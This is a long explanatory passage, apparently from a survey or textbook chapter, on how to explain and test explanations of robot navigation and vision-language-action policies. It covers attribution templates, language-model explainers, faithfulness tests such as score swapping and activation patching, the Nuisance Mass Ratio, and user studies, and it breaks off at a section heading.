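The program picks the object with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and fills in its name, distance and direction. The sign determines whether the program prints "faster" or "slower". The result is: "The robot is driving at 0.3 metres per second. Its speed is most sensitive to the distance to the chair, 0.9 metres ahead. If the chair were ten centimetres further away, the robot would drive about four centimetres per second faster."

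Two more rules make the template safer. If another object scores at least half as much as the first, the program names both. If every score is below 0.05, it prints "No single object strongly affects the speed". Without the second rule, the template would always name an object as the cause, even when the robot is crossing an empty hall.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses templates to explain language models, filling them with only the highest-scoring sentences or words of a text. This keeps the explanation close to the scores. One variant combines the top sentence with its top words. A robot's template could similarly name an object and its highest-scoring part, such as "the cabinet, mainly its handle".

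The wording also has to match what the attribution method measures. Interventional Significance Scores and gradient-weighted attention don't measure what happens when an object moves away, so a template that uses these scores for a robot arm can only print something like "The movement depended most on the part of the image that shows the bowl". Even that is too strong if the scores come from plain attention.

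### Claims that need more than scores

Small changes in wording can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one:

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The speed is most sensitive to the distance to the chair. | Object scores |
| The robot would drive slightly faster if the chair were slightly further away. | Object scores with their signs |
| The robot would drive faster if the chair were gone. | A run without the chair |
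| The robot slowed down because it got closer to the chair. | A comparison with an earlier moment |
| The robot slowed down to avoid hitting the chair. | Evidence about what the braking is for |
| The robot slowed down because it feared hitting the chair. | Evidence that the robot can feel fear |

Explaining why a robot slowed down requires a comparison with an earlier moment, because a gradient describes only the current speed. Integrated gradients can make this comparison if the baseline is the robot's input from two seconds earlier. If the speed has since fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 m/s, the scores add up to −0.3. A score of −0.25 for the chair would then support the sentence "Getting closer to the chair accounts for most of the slowdown".

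The purpose of the braking is harder to establish. The training penalties for collisions, closeness to obstacles and jerky motion could each have taught the policy to brake early, and the scores are the same whichever one did. No score or rerun of the policy would be evidence of fear.

### Few causes and an answer to "why not?"

A true sentence about the chair may still not answer the bystander's question. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2024) summarises a survey by the computer scientist Tim Miller on how people explain things to each other. People select a few of the many contributing causes, preferring those that are unusual, relevant and simple. They also ask contrastive questions, such as the earlier "why didn't it just drive round?"

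An object can have a high importance score without being unusual, though Tekkesinoglu and Kunze treat a high score as a sign that something is unusual. A wall might score highly every time the robot drives down a corridor, while a bucket in the corridor scores a little less, but a person would mention the bucket. A program could make the same choice by comparing each object's score with its usual score in that place.

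*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas et al., 2026) uses a psychological model in which people imagine similar situations and prefer causes that correlate with the event across those situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking rather than the tree, because in most similar situations the driver would still have crashed without that tree, but not without the alcohol. A gradient cannot make this distinction because it measures only the effect of tiny changes to a single situation.

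To explain why a VLN policy chose "forward" instead of "left", subtract­ing each object's contribution to "left" from its contribution to "forward" is more useful than ranking objects by their contribution to "forward" alone. Suppose a sofa contributes 0.50 to the score for "forward" and 0.45 to the score for "left", while an open door contributes 0.20 and −0.20. The sofa ranks first for "forward", but it supports both moves almost equally. The difference is 0.05 for the sofa and 0.40 for the door, so the explanation should name the door.

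This subtraction works for plain gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, as long as both moves use the same baseline. It doesn't work for gradient-weighted attention that sets negative products to zero, because the door's −0.20 would already be zero.

### Scene graphs and ranked relations

In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) present an early system that chose its causes automatically. They designed it to explain to untrained people why a robot had failed to pick something up. An earlier method would report only that a credit card was "occluded", whereas theirs could name the newspaper on top of it.

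The system starts with a scene graph. Each node is an object with a name and at most one attribute, such as "fragile", and each link is a spatial relation. For the card, the graph might contain "card underneath newspaper", "card on desk" and "card near lamp". Das and Chernova trained a network to predict the relations and attributes using 188 simulated household images, averaging 13 objects each. It predicted relations with 84.9% accuracy, but it received the objects' correct names and outlines, which a real robot would have to work out itself.

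An unranked explanation lists every relation that involves the card, so the newspaper is hard to pick out from the desk and the lamp. The ranked version compares the relations two at a time. Classifiers predict which of the two better describes the cause of the failure, or whether they are equally good. The better one moves up the ranking, or both do if they tie. The template then gives the top relation as the reason, as in "The robot could not pick up the credit card because it is underneath the newspaper," and it can name two causes when relations tie.

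Das and Chernova tested the explanations online with 90 people, 15 in each of six groups. One group received no explanations, and another received explanations from the earlier method. The other four received ranked or unranked explanations, either generated by the system or built from the correct relations. Everyone first diagnosed 16 failures and suggested remedies without help, then did the same for 16 new failures with any explanations their group received. The researchers measured how much each person improved.

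Across all failures, both kinds of ranked explanation improved diagnosis significantly more than no explanation, the earlier method or the unranked lists. But when a failure had several spatial causes, only ranked explanations built from the correct relations helped significantly. For these failures, Das and Chernova scored the share of correct causes that people selected and did not deduct for wrong ones, so selecting extra causes could never lower a score. The earlier method made people worse at diagnosing failures caused by an object's attributes, because it could only give spatial reasons.

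These results show that selecting causes is useful, but the explanations don't come from the robot's policy. The classifiers learned from labels that people assigned using their knowledge of each failure. If the robot had dropped a card because of a faulty motor, the system would still have named the newspaper as the cause. Object scores could replace the classifiers and tie the choice of object to the policy. The relation between the objects would still only describe the scene, because a high score for the newspaper doesn't show that the policy responded to the newspaper being on top of the card.

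### Language models with a table of importances

Language models can answer follow-up questions, which a template cannot. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a table of how important each kind of object was to a network that classifies street scenes. They removed one kind of object at a time and recorded the probability of the network's answer. They rescaled the results so that the removal that left the probability highest scored 0 and the one that left it lowest scored 10.

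In one scene, the network predicted "parking lot" with a probability of 52%. Removing the cars lowered this to 17%, so cars scored 10. Removing the driveways raised it to 76%, so driveways scored 0. Removing the fences left it at 52%, but fences scored 4, because a score of 0 represents the effect of removing the driveways rather than no effect. If a language model is given only the scores, its input doesn't show that the fences made no difference.

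GPT-4's wording introduced another error by putting a small difference ahead of a large one. When the user asked how a parking lot differs from an industrial area, GPT-4 answered that they differ mainly in buildings and poles, although poles scored 3 for one and 4 for the other. It mentioned driveways only afterwards, although they scored 0 and 10. The answer sounds reasonable, and the numbers in it are correct.

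GPT-4's choice of causes fully matched the expected selection in 76% of the 42 scenes, and GPT-3.5's did in 24%. GPT-3.5 also twice named objects that weren't in the table. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze judged the answers themselves, without a user study.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check for such texts. A language model extracts the rank, sign and value of every feature from the text, a program compares them with the original table of Shapley values, and the model that wrote the text corrects any mismatches. This check would catch a wrong number or sign, but it would catch the answer about the poles only if the table also listed the differences between the two kinds of scene.

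### A decision tree that imitates the policy

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead give the language model a description of the policy's behaviour. They train a decision tree to choose the same actions as the policy. For each action, a program follows the tree from top to bottom and gives the language model the conditions along the way, such as that a certain room is unexplored.

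They tested this in a simulated building where one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. An agent with the "Rescue" strategy clears rubble as soon as it finds some, while one with the "Search" strategy explores every room first. Sometimes both strategies lead to the same next step, such as going east. In 20 such cases where the agent was following Search, GPT-4 named the right strategy 18 times when given the tree's conditions. It was never right when given examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no information about the behaviour. It described the agent as a rescuer, which is what one would expect in a building full of victims.

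In a study with 29 participants, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next action were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations from behaviour examples. This suggests that the example-based explanations may have been worse than no explanation. Yet participants did not clearly prefer the tree-based explanations to the example-based ones. Some noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also did not reliably detect false statements, so leaving the checking to users would be unwise.

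The tree needs a list of facts as input and can't use camera images directly. It also imitates only the policy's behavior, so its explanation may not match the policy's actual process, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Questions to a simulator

Gyevnár and colleagues' system, AXIS, lets the language model run its own experiments in a driving simulator. The model can send commands such as "remove vehicle 1" or "what if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane?" It then reads the result, drafts an explanation and chooses the next experiment, for up to ten rounds.

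In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and brakes for a turn, and the second car changes lanes to avoid slowing down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 attributed the lane change to the first car moving ahead and creating space. With AXIS, it correctly identified the car cutting in as the cause.

The evaluation covered ten scenarios and five language models. Claude 3.5, another language model, judged the explanations. AXIS raised the correctness rating by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge predicted the car's goal more accurately when given explanations from four of the five models, but it predicted the next action more accurately with explanations from two models and less accurately with those from the other three.

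These gains probably overstate how much AXIS helps. Gyevnár and colleagues report the best explanation from any round, chosen by the judge's own ratings for correctness and preference, while the models without a simulator had no rounds to choose from. Most of the gains are also not much larger than the standard errors.

AXIS did badly when another driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden from view. The language models described all drivers as sensible and never proposed an experiment in which one behaved irrationally. GPT-4 made a similar mistake about the Search agents. In both cases, the models based their explanations on what usually makes sense rather than on what happened.

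### Separate explainers for separate components

Many robots run several programs, and the cause of a failure may lie outside any neural policy. HEXAR (Love, Gebellí et al., 2026) has a separate explainer for each part of a home-assistance robot. For example, the navigation explainer reads logs, while the explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model to answer "why this and not that?" questions. If a part has failed, HEXAR uses that part's explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses one.

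Love and colleagues created 20 situations with known causes, such as a robot that couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. With different tasks and questions, these gave 180 test cases. Three of the researchers rated the explanations without knowing which system had produced them:

| System | Found the cause | Included a false statement | Found the cause with no false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
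| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% |
| All explainers, combined by a language model | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |

Running every explainer usually revealed the cause too, but it also introduced errors. For the robot on its charger, the combined explanation correctly mentioned the charging but wrongly added that the robot had planned to skip the kitchen. So giving the language model more information can make its explanation worse.

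HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 cases, and it helped that the failed part was often known. A VLA policy that turns images directly into movements has no separate parts to choose from. Only one of HEXAR's explainers uses attribution scores, and it explains why the robot recommended a particular pizza.

### Obstacles and a planned path

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a robot guide dog that comments on its route in at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". A language model writes the comments from the planned path and the names, distances and positions of detected obstacles. It receives no information about why the planner chose the path, which might turn right simply because the goal is there. Yet most listeners would take the example to mean that the robot is moving right because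 of the chair.

Twelve people walked with the robot, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten sighted people wearing eye masks. They rated three versions for satisfaction and trust on scales from 1 to 5:

| Information given to the language model | Time between comments | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 3 s | 3.30 | not given |
| Obstacles and path | 3 s | 3.74 | 3.81 |
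| Obstacles and path, with a longer history | 2 s | 3.26 | 3.49 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference among these averages was in satisfaction, between the two versions with path information. The more frequent comments bothered sighted participants, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded.

Satisfaction and trust ratings were closely correlated (0.95), but neither measured whether the comments were true. Both participants who were blind or visually impaired said the robot's definite tone made it more trustworthy. Yet the robot sometimes announced turns that didn't exist, and its detector missed walls and support beams that some participants bumped into. Young and colleagues did not measure whether the comments helped people predict the robot's movements.

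### Changing the scores to test the text

The guide dog illustrates the main risk with language models. A fluent sentence may read the same whatever the policy computed, because the language model can write it from the scene and the action alone. The information it receives limits how much the policy's reasons can affect the text. The table considers two policies that choose the same action for different reasons:

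| Information given to the language model | Could the explanation differ between the policies? |
|---|---|
| Object scores | Yes, if the scores reflect the different reasons |
| Conditions from a decision tree | Only if the policies act differently in other situations |
| Simulated experiments | Only if the policies respond differently to a change that the model tries |
| Obstacles and planned path | No, if the path is the same |

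Even when the scores contain the right information, the language model may not use it. A simple test is to change the scores and see whether the text changes. In the earlier scene with a person and a half-hidden coat stand, the coat stand has the highest score. If we swap the two objects' scores, keep the scene and the action the same, and generate the explanation again, it should name the person instead of the coat stand. If it names the person both times, the model is basing its choice on what usually makes robots slow down, not on the scores.

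The experimenter should also generate several explanations with unchanged scores, because a language model's wording can vary by chance. If the named object changes in 90 of 100 scenes after an exchange and in 5 of 100 without one, the text clearly depends on the scores. Reversing a sign should turn "faster" into "slower", and setting all scores to zero should produce an explanation that names no object as a cause. A correctly programmed template always passes these tests.

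*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a system that recognises emotions from facial movements, such as raised cheeks. A text generator had learned to name the movements behind each decision. When the researchers switched off a movement inside the system, the generator stopped mentioning it only 6% of the time. It was naming movements that usually occur together or with that emotion. The researchers then made the generator much less likely to name a movement whose internal value was low. After this change, switching off an influential movement reliably removed it from the text.

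A robot's language model could be similarly restricted to naming only objects that score above a threshold. This would keep the person out of the explanation when only the coat stand matters. It would not prevent the claim that the robot feared the coat stand, so the verbs need restricting too.

Another approach is to train the language model to write explanations from which a reader can work out the action. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this without showing the model the action, so it can't just restate what the agent did. Other language models stand in for the readers during training. The method improved predictions of the agents' decisions in a strategy game and in question-answering tasks. But an explanation can lead to the right prediction for the wrong reason. A reader told "There is a person ahead, so the robot will slow down" would correctly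 predict the braking even if the robot brakes because of the coat stand.

Some VLA policies write their own reasoning text before they act. Testing whether the action depends on this text requires changing the text and checking whether the action changes accordingly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls a policy mechanistically faithful if its action depends on the text in this way. Reading the text alongside the action can show that the two agree, but they would also agree if the policy computed both from the image and never used the text.

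## Testing whether the explanation is true of the policy

An experimenter can test an explanation of a robot's behaviour like any other causal claim, by changing the object it names and checking whether the robot reacts as the explanation predicts. Researchers have often skipped this test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about behaviour that relied on heat maps. Only three of these claims came with further experiments, and one of those experiments relied on heat maps again.

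### From a heat map to a prediction

Some claims are impossible to test. One paper in the survey claimed that a game-playing network had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could refute this. Atrey and colleagues therefore suggest a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are highlighted, so the network has learned to represent something specific, which leads to a specific behaviour. "The box confused the robot" does not meet this standard, but "the robot slowed down because of the box" does, because it predicts that the robot will keep its speed if somebody takes the box away.

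Atrey and colleagues tried this on two Atari games, using versions in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Once the ball has opened a tunnel through the wall, heat maps are often bright around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the network has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But its brightness depended heavily on its position on the screen. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was dimmer on the left of the screen and brighter on the right, and moving the ball and the paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

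In Amidar, the player walks through a maze and avoids enemies. The heat maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by holding it constant or replacing it with random numbers. These changes affected how many points the network earned, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness on the heat map hardly changed. The heat map correctly indicated that the displayed score influenced how the network played, but it could not show which numbers would harm its performance.

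Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, the brightness of enemies had no consistent relationship with their distance from the player, although they had also seemed brighter when they were close. Moving the enemies closer or further away had practically no effect on their brightness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

The tunnel and enemy experiments measured changes in the heat map rather than in the network's moves. The network may well avoid nearby enemies without the map showing it. These results are evidence against inferring behaviour from heat maps, but they don't establish what the networks had learned. Atrey and colleagues also used only one type of network. They conclude that heat maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested in separate experiments.

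### Whether the map changes when the action does

Zhang and colleagues tested ISS, their method of blurring random parts of the image. In 1,000 simulated episodes, they disturbed only the parts of the image irrelevant to the task, by adding a texture, warping the picture or blurring blocks of it. For each episode, they measured how much the action and the heat map changed, because a faithful map should change more when the action changes more.

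For ISS, the correlations between the two changes were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 under the three kinds of disturbance. For attention, they were 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56. For token norm, which scores a patch by the overall size of the numbers that represent it, they were 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40.

ISS has an advantage in this test because it itself measures changes in the action. The blurred blocks are also the same kind of mask that ISS uses. However, ISS beat attention by 0.14 to 0.16 for every kind of disturbance, so the shared mask doesn't explain its lead. The weak baselines are a bigger problem. Both come from the image encoder, which processes the picture before the policy combines it with the instruction, so neither reflects the action. Gradient-weighted attention would have been a fairer comparison.

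The test also doesn't account for where the map changes. Suppose a disturbance on the wall moves the arm, and the heat map becomes brighter over the cup. The map scores well because it changed along with the action, even though it highlights the wrong thing. A more direct test of location is to hide the highlighted region and compare the effect with that of hiding random regions, as Yao and colleagues did for navigation.

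Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the maps stay the same when noise in irrelevant regions barely affects the action. The average similarity between the maps with and without noise was 0.995 for ISS, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for token norm. Token norm was the most stable method here but the worst in the other test. Both results are possible because a map that never changed would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

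### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

A faithful heat map can reveal that a policy relies on the wrong things. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues divide each image into three regions: the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. They call the last region "nuisance". The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the most important patches that lie in it:

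$$\text{NMR@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k \cap N|}{|H_k|}\right]$$

$H_k$ is the set of highest-scoring patches that together make up $k$% of the total ISS, $N$ is the set of nuisance patches, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images.

Suppose the patch scores in one image add up to 100, and the four highest are 3.0, 2.8, 2.2 and 2.0, which together make up 10% of the total. If two of these patches show the gripper, one shows the cup and one shows wallpaper, NMR@10 is 1/4. The formula counts patches rather than adding up their scores, so the result is the same whether the wallpaper scored 3.0 or 2.0.

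Zhang and colleagues computed NMR for the π0.5 policy in 41 simulated tasks, with 25 attempts per task and five random seeds. The correlation between NMR@10 and the success rate was −0.77, so the policy tended to fail more often in tasks where more of the important patches lay on the background. This was the strongest correlation among the five values of $k$ they tried, which ranged from 1 to 20. All five correlations come from one model, and Zhang and colleagues list tests on other models as future work.

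The correlation could have several explanations besides harm from the background. The policy succeeded 59% of the time on the 18 tasks it had trained on and 24% of the time on the 23 new ones. If NMR is higher in unfamiliar tasks, it may add little to knowing that a task is unfamiliar. A correlation among the 23 new tasks alone would be more convincing. The five seeds also add little independent evidence, because the success rate for a given task was often nearly the same across them.

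Object size could matter too. With a random heat map, the expected NMR is the share of the image that the nuisance region covers. A task with small objects therefore has a higher NMR by chance, and it may also be harder. The masks add to this problem because they are coarse. Each block in their 7 by 7 grid covers about five of the 16 by 16 patches in a camera image, so wallpaper next to a cup shares blocks with the cup and receives some of its score.

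NMR also depends on the camera. In a task where the robot closes a jar, Zhang and colleagues computed it under four kinds of disturbance and got values between 0.02 and 0.15 for the wrist camera and between 0.24 and 0.56 for the front camera. A policy with a low NMR can still fail. The table counts as relevant, so a policy that finds the jar by its distance from the table's edge would have a low NMR but fail if somebody moved the jar.

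The most useful follow-up would be to change the background and see whether success changes, because a policy's sensitivity to an input does not reliably predict how much the policy needs it. For example, when Makowski and colleagues blurred past images, CorrectNav's individual moves were quite sensitive to the blurring, but its success rate fell only from 56% to 36% with 90% of the images blurred. AwareVLN's moves were less sensitive, yet its success rate fell from 58% to 16%.

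### Overlap with regions that people marked

Makowski and colleagues also compared heat maps with human judgement. They took 200 decision points from simulated routes and marked by hand the parts of each image that mattered for the next move. Then they measured how much of the brightest 1% of each heat map lay inside the marked regions, and repeated this for larger shares of the map, up to the brightest half:

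| Policy | ISS, brightest 1% | Integrated gradients, brightest 1% | ISS, brightest 50% | Integrated gradients, brightest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 66% | 52% | 36% | 37% |
| AwareVLN | 60% | 46% | 40% | 38% |
| DualVLN | 55% | 42% | 39% | 40% |
| NaVILA | 48% | 47% | 34% | 37% |

ISS has the higher overlap at its brightest points, though by only one percentage point for NaVILA. Over the brightest half of the map, the two methods hardly differ.

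A random map would score the share of the image that the marked regions cover. Makowski and colleagues report no such baseline, but the table allows a rough estimate. For CorrectNav, 36% of the brightest half lies inside the marked regions, so the regions cover at least 18% of the image. They cover at most 36% if the darker half has no more of its area inside them than the brighter half does. The 66% for the brightest points is therefore about two to four times the score expected by chance.

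The one-third of the brightest points that missed are harder to interpret. Suppose the instruction is to stop by the window and the heat map highlights a rug. The policy may be using the rug, in which case the map is faithful and the policy has learned a poor rule. Or the policy may be using the window, and the map is wrong. Or the annotator may have overlooked something, for instance that the rug shows where the free floor ends. The overlap is the same in all three cases. An experimenter could tell them apart by removing the rug and then the window, and seeing which change affects the move.

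Makowski and colleagues attribute the misses of integrated gradients to fading gradients, but they suggest that ISS misses occur because the policies rely on accidental patterns in their training data. The comparison supports part of this account. Both methods explain the same policy, so the gap between them must come from the methods. But the comparison doesn't show that the policy causes the remaining ISS misses.

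High overlap is ambiguous as well. A program that highlighted every door and staircase without using the policy might score well, because people often mark them too. Overlap measures plausibility, and as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, human judgement is a poor test of faithfulness.

Deleting words from an instruction may also fail to show whether a policy uses them. Makowski and colleagues deleted groups of one, three or five words and recorded whether the planned path changed. For AwareVLN, no deletion changed the path in 48% of the samples, compared with 3% for NaVILA. AwareVLN may have ignored the deleted words, or it may have inferred them from the rest of the sentence. Makowski and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they replaced words with their opposites, which makes it harder for a policy to infer the original words.

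### Changing the policy from the inside

An experimenter can also change the policy's internal state while keeping the input the same. Each layer of a transformer adds up thousands of fixed lists of numbers, using weights that depend on the input. Some of these lists raise the probability of particular words, such as "left". In DualVLN, Makowski and colleagues set the weights of the lists for one concept to 10 and those for the opposite concept to −10.

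With "forward" strengthened and "turn" weakened, forward moves rose by 3.2%, left turns fell by 19.3% and right turns fell by 0.8%. With "left" strengthened and "right" weakened, left turns rose by 7.8% and right turns fell by 3.0%. These changes go in the expected direction, although DualVLN outputs its moves as symbols rather than words. But the experiment covered only five episodes and did not include a comparison with randomly chosen lists.

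A second experiment had such a control. AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a move, in 12% of calls with its normal camera but only 3% with a lower fisheye camera. Makowski and colleagues computed the average difference between its internal states when it reasoned and when it didn't, then added this difference to the state at one layer. As they scaled up the added difference, AwareVLN reasoned in 20%, 55%, 90% and 100% of calls. Adding a random list of numbers instead left the rate at 3% or below.

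On a real robot, the same change raised success from 37.2% to 74.4%. These percentages match 43 trials in which 16 runs succeeded unaided and 16 of the other 27 succeeded after the change. The operator applied the change only after a run had failed, so each of those 27 runs had a second chance. Without a comparison in which the robot tried again unaided, it is unclear how much the added reasoning contributed.

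Internal changes like these show what can influence a policy, but explaining a particular move requires knowing what caused it. Even if strengthening the concept "left" makes the robot turn left, the robot may have turned left at the last junction for another reason. A better test would be to weaken the concept at that junction and check whether the robot still turns left.

### Objects and remembered places

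Even a faithful highlight on an object does not show how the policy uses that object. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a VLA policy that had learned to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot dropped the soup off the table.

This policy might use the basket only to recognise which task it is in, and then make the movement that usually goes with that task. Blurring or removing the basket would then change the action, and a heat map could correctly highlight the basket. The movement would depend on the basket, but it would be false to say that the robot is reaching for where it sees the basket.

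Grant and colleagues looked for such stored movements inside several policies. They recorded the internal states of π0.5 during one task, then copied them into the policy during a second task with a different scene and instruction. They copied the states at every time step, in layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer part that computes the movements. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the actions were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the second task. The robot completed the second task in only 2.6% of cases.

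The result varies by policy and measure. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. For π0.5, comparing the hand's whole path gave 86–91% on two sets of tasks.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real robot arm that could put a soft toy in a bowl or stack two blocks. With states copied from the block task, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 attempts, even though the instruction was about the toy. With states copied from the toy task and an instruction to stack the blocks, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 attempts. Without copied states, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 attempts. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 attempts with copied states, the arm went to the old position, even when this meant closing its gripper on nothing.

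This shows that the copied states encode a movement to a place rather than an instruction to find an object. It is weaker evidence about how the policy normally behaves, because layers 16 and 17 are close to the output. The network has probably worked out most of the movement by then, so copying those layers resembles replaying the motor commands. When Grant and colleagues ran the policy without copying in any states, the arm went to the object's new position, so the policy must have used the camera image to find the object, at least over that distance.

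Better evidence that policies remember places comes from moving objects without changing the network. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which small changes of position reduced the success of two VLA policies to zero, and π0.5 reached at most 38%. An experimenter can test a single explanation the same way, by moving the basket five centimetres and measuring how far the end of the movement shifts. If it also shifts five centimetres, the policy locates the basket, and if it doesn't shift, the policy only recognises the basket. Anything in between would need a more careful explanation than "It is reaching for the basket".

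A policy can also encode its instruction without following it. For every policy they tested that takes instructions, Grant and colleagues could identify the kind of instruction from the policy's internal states with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Without an instruction, its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% in one set of tasks, and from 92.6% to 5.8% in another, where the same scene allows several goals and so indicates the task less clearly. An explanation that cites the instruction is therefore more credible in the second set, but showing that the network encodes the instruction doesn't prove the explanation in either set.

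### Gradient estimates of internal effects

Copying internal states is slow because each layer needs its own run of the policy. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all layers at once. It needs one run with the original input, one with a changed input and one backward pass:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{changed}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the state of a layer, $M$ is the quantity of interest, and the gradient comes from the run with the changed input. The formula assumes that $M$ changes at a constant rate between the two states.

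This estimate can fail for the same reason as plain gradients. In the earlier example, the robot's speed rises with the free space up to one metre and then stays at 1 m/s. If the changed run has two metres of free space and the original had half a metre, restoring the original value would lower the speed by 0.5 m/s. But the gradient at two metres is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared the estimates with the results of actually copying the states. The instructions of simulated tasks were changed, for example by replacing "left" with "right", replacing an object with an unrelated one, or deleting the whole sentence. $M$ was the error of the predicted movement compared with a demonstration. The correlation between the estimates and the actual results was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.09 for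 π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Some of the worst errors for π0.5 occurred on instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, the estimated effect was close to zero, but copying the states had a large effect. Leaving out these instructions improved the ranking of the layers somewhat (from 0.10 to 0.25) but did not improve the estimated effect sizes.

These results show that a gradient method can work well on one VLA policy and fail on another, even though both generate movements in a similar way. They concern changes to the instruction and their effects inside the part of the network that computes movements, so they don't show that gradient heat maps of the image are wrong for π0.5. Still, anyone who uses gradient-weighted attention to explain π0.5 should check at least some of the scores by hiding the patches and running the policy again.

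### Masks and unfamiliar images

Hiding patches has the same problem as painting an object out of a camera image. The policy may react to the unnatural picture rather than to the missing object, and training does not determine how it should respond to such a picture. Atrey and colleagues raised this objection to the heat maps of game-playing networks, which are made by changing pixels in ways the game could not.

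Blurring is the usual compromise. It avoids the hard edges and unnatural colour of a grey rectangle, but it hides less. A blurred red cup is still a red blob, and a policy that responds to red objects may act as before. The cup then gets a low score even though the policy depends on it.

Zhang and colleagues' theory uses a different replacement, the average representation of all image patches in the training data. They argue that this keeps the input within the range of the policy's training data. But an average may not resemble any of the individual representations that went into it. Their experiments don't test the argument, because their heat maps use blurring instead.

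The effect of a mask can also depend on how familiar the scene is. With Zhang and colleagues' preferred setting, blurring changed the action by an average of 0.0010 in tasks from the training data and 0.0064 in new tasks. The policy may depend more on visual detail when the task is new, or it may be less stable in new tasks, so that any disturbance has a larger effect. The average change is consistent with both explanations.

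The control described earlier, hiding an equal number of random patches, is meant to show how much of the effect comes from the strangeness of the image. But most random patches will usually show walls or floor, and blurring a plain wall hardly changes the image. For a fair comparison, the control patches should have as much texture as the highlighted ones, for instance by being on an unrelated object.

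The objection applies to copied internal states too. Grant and colleagues measured how far their copied states were from the states that normally occur in π0.5. At layer 16, the average distance was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for ordinary states. As a control, they also inserted random states of the same size, which were at least as unusual. In 200 episodes with these random states, the robot's actions were closer to the recorded task 45.5% of the time, about what chance would produce, so unusual states alone don't make the robot carry out the recorded task.

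The most direct way to answer the objection is to change the scene instead of the image, as Atrey and colleagues did in their games and Grant and colleagues did with the real arm. The camera then produces an ordinary picture. But changing the scene is less selective than editing the image. Moving a basket also moves its shadow, may uncover something behind it, and alters how far the arm has to stretch. If the robot then fails, the experimenter has to rule out these other causes, for example by moving the basket in several directions or by moving only the object behind it.

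## Testing whether people understand the robot better

An explanation can be true of the policy and still teach people nothing. Researchers often report that an explanation improved "understanding", but their studies measure at least four different things:

| Measure | Example question for a participant | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the display | Which object has the thickest outline? | The display |
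| Predicting the robot | Where will the robot go next? | The robot's movement |
| Feeling informed | Did you understand why the robot slowed down? | None, because this is an opinion |
| Trusting the robot appropriately | Would you step in front of it now? | Whether the robot would stop in time |

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, someone could rank the outlines perfectly and still be unable to predict which way the robot will turn.

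### Outlines and rays in virtual reality

De Heuvel and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bonn, tested their object outlines on 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets. Each participant stood at a fixed spot in a simulated room and watched the robot drive towards a green ring on the floor. Depending on the scene, the headset showed the outlines, the lidar's 360 rays, both or neither. The outlines were thicker for objects with higher scores, and the rays turned from green to red when they hit something.

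Each of the four conditions had its own 12 scenes, for 48 in total, and each scene had five obstacles. Every participant got a different one of the 24 possible orders of conditions, so practice could not favour one condition.

In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the display stayed on for another second. The participant then pointed at the five objects in order of their importance to the robot. The experimenter had explained the outlines and the lidar beforehand, and everyone had done two practice scenes.

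### Counting pairs with Kendall's tau

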